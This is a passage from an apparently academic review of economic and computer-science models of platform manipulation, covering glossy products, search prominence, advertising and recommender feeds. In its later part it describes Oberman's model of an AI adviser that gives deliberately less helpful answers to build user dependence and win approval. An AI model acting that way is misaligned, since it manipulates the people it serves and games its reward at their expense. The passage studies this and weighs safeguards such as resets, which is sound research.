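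Economists have studied manipulation of consumers who understand some of what a platform is doing. In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024), a platform offers a user one of several products at a time, and she gradually learns which are good. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning they hide their faults for a while. Examples include mobile games that let beginners win and catchy content that social media platforms offer early on.

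Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 products 50 are good, 25 are bad and glossy, and 25 are bad and plain. The user can't tell them apart at first, but the platform knows which are glossy from data on similar users. It can help her by offering only the other 75, two-thirds of which are good. Or it can offer the glossy ones, whose flaws she won't notice while the gloss lasts, so she keeps buying. If it offers one of the other 75, there is a one-in-three chance that she will eventually find it is bad and stop.

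Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform's knowledge benefits users when gloss wears off quickly and harms them when it lasts. A larger range of products then increases the harm, because the platform has more glossy ones to choose from. The user in their model knows that glossy products exist and updates her beliefs correctly from her own experience. Her one mistake is that she doesn't realise what the platform knows, so she learns nothing from its choice of what to offer.

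Correcting that mistake could stop the manipulation. An earlier version, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023), states that such manipulation would be impossible if consumers were fully rational and understood what platforms can learn. The 2024 version makes a narrower claim in a footnote: in one equilibrium, though others may exist, the user treats any offer other than the product she currently thinks best as a sign of manipulation, so the platform can't use its extra information. The platform then can't use that information to help her either, so she misses better recommendations when gloss wears off quickly.

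Suspicion works less well when the platform also controls how hard it is to look elsewhere. In *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026), a consumer draws conclusions from which of two products a platform displays prominently. If the algorithm is secret, those conclusions depend on her guess about how it works, so several equilibria are possible. In some, the platform always promotes the same product, and she learns nothing from its prominence. The platform can't control how she interprets the display, but it can still exploit the effort of searching further.

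Naive consumers can also make sophisticated ones worse off. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2024) models a population in which some people think digital advertisements are more informative than they are. These people overestimate the advertised product and buy too much of it, which raises its price for everyone, including consumers who see through the advertisements. Both groups are worse off than if the platform charged a subscription, and the harm is greater if the platform can offer plans that separate them. Vigilant users in the constructed example are in a similar position, since the recommender provokes them only because others might click.

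All of these models concern people's beliefs about products, and sophistication protects those beliefs better than it would protect against tampering with their preferences. A consumer who knows that a seller is exaggerating can discount the claim and reach the right belief. A user who knows that a feed is steering her toward liking something has a reason to avoid it, but she may still grow to like it if she keeps watching.

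### The missing model

No published recommender model, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to include both preferences that recommendations can change and a user who foresees the change and acts on it. A search could easily miss one, since economists, control theorists and computer scientists use different terms for the same things. The closest models each include some of these features.

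| Model | What the system can change in the user | Whether she looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Her interests | No |
| Mollabagher and Naghizadeh | Her opinions | No, she reacts after they drift |
| Haupt and colleagues | Nothing | Yes |
| Cen and colleagues | Nothing | Yes |
| Shirali | Nothing | Yes |
| Acemoglu and colleagues (glossy products) | Her beliefs about products | Yes, but she overlooks what the platform knows |

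Becker and Murphy's consumer has changing tastes and looks ahead, but nobody chooses what to show her. The constructed example includes all three elements, but it has only two kinds of item and one possible change.

The closest recent model concerns AI advisers instead of feeds. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies an adviser that can act only by giving advice, and assumes that the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice grows with use. In each round, the adviser can give its most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds dependence. Its reward is the person's approval, which rises with dependence because people who rely on advice question it less.

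In Oberman's numerical example, an answer that builds dependence lowers approval by 0.1 now and raises it by about 0.01 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, it takes 15 later rounds for the gains from the first such answer to make up for the loss. The adviser's best policy is therefore to build dependence in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. In the constructed example, the recommender likewise gives up a click now for a higher click rate later.

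Oberman's model only partly drops premise 5. The human chooses her own actions sensibly in the rounds when she doesn't follow the advice, but her dependence grows by a fixed rule, and she can't decide to rely on the adviser less. Her preferences don't change either, and Oberman leaves changing preferences to future work.

His results do suggest a protection that doesn't require her to do anything. If a reset returns her dependence to its starting level before increasing it can bring the adviser a net benefit, the adviser has no reason to increase it. A hard limit on the adviser's influence caps how much control she can lose from then on, but may leave the incentive in place. Neither measure undoes the effects of past advice, and both give up some useful help.

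A reset would be harder to apply to a feed. Deleting the recommender's records would not undo the change in the user's taste, which would keep producing clicks. The platform would instead have to shorten the period over which the recommender counts its reward. In the constructed example, a recommender that counted only rewards from the current round and the next would never provoke even a passive user. It would have no incentive to change her, but it could still do so by accident, as Carroll and colleagues' myopic recommender did.
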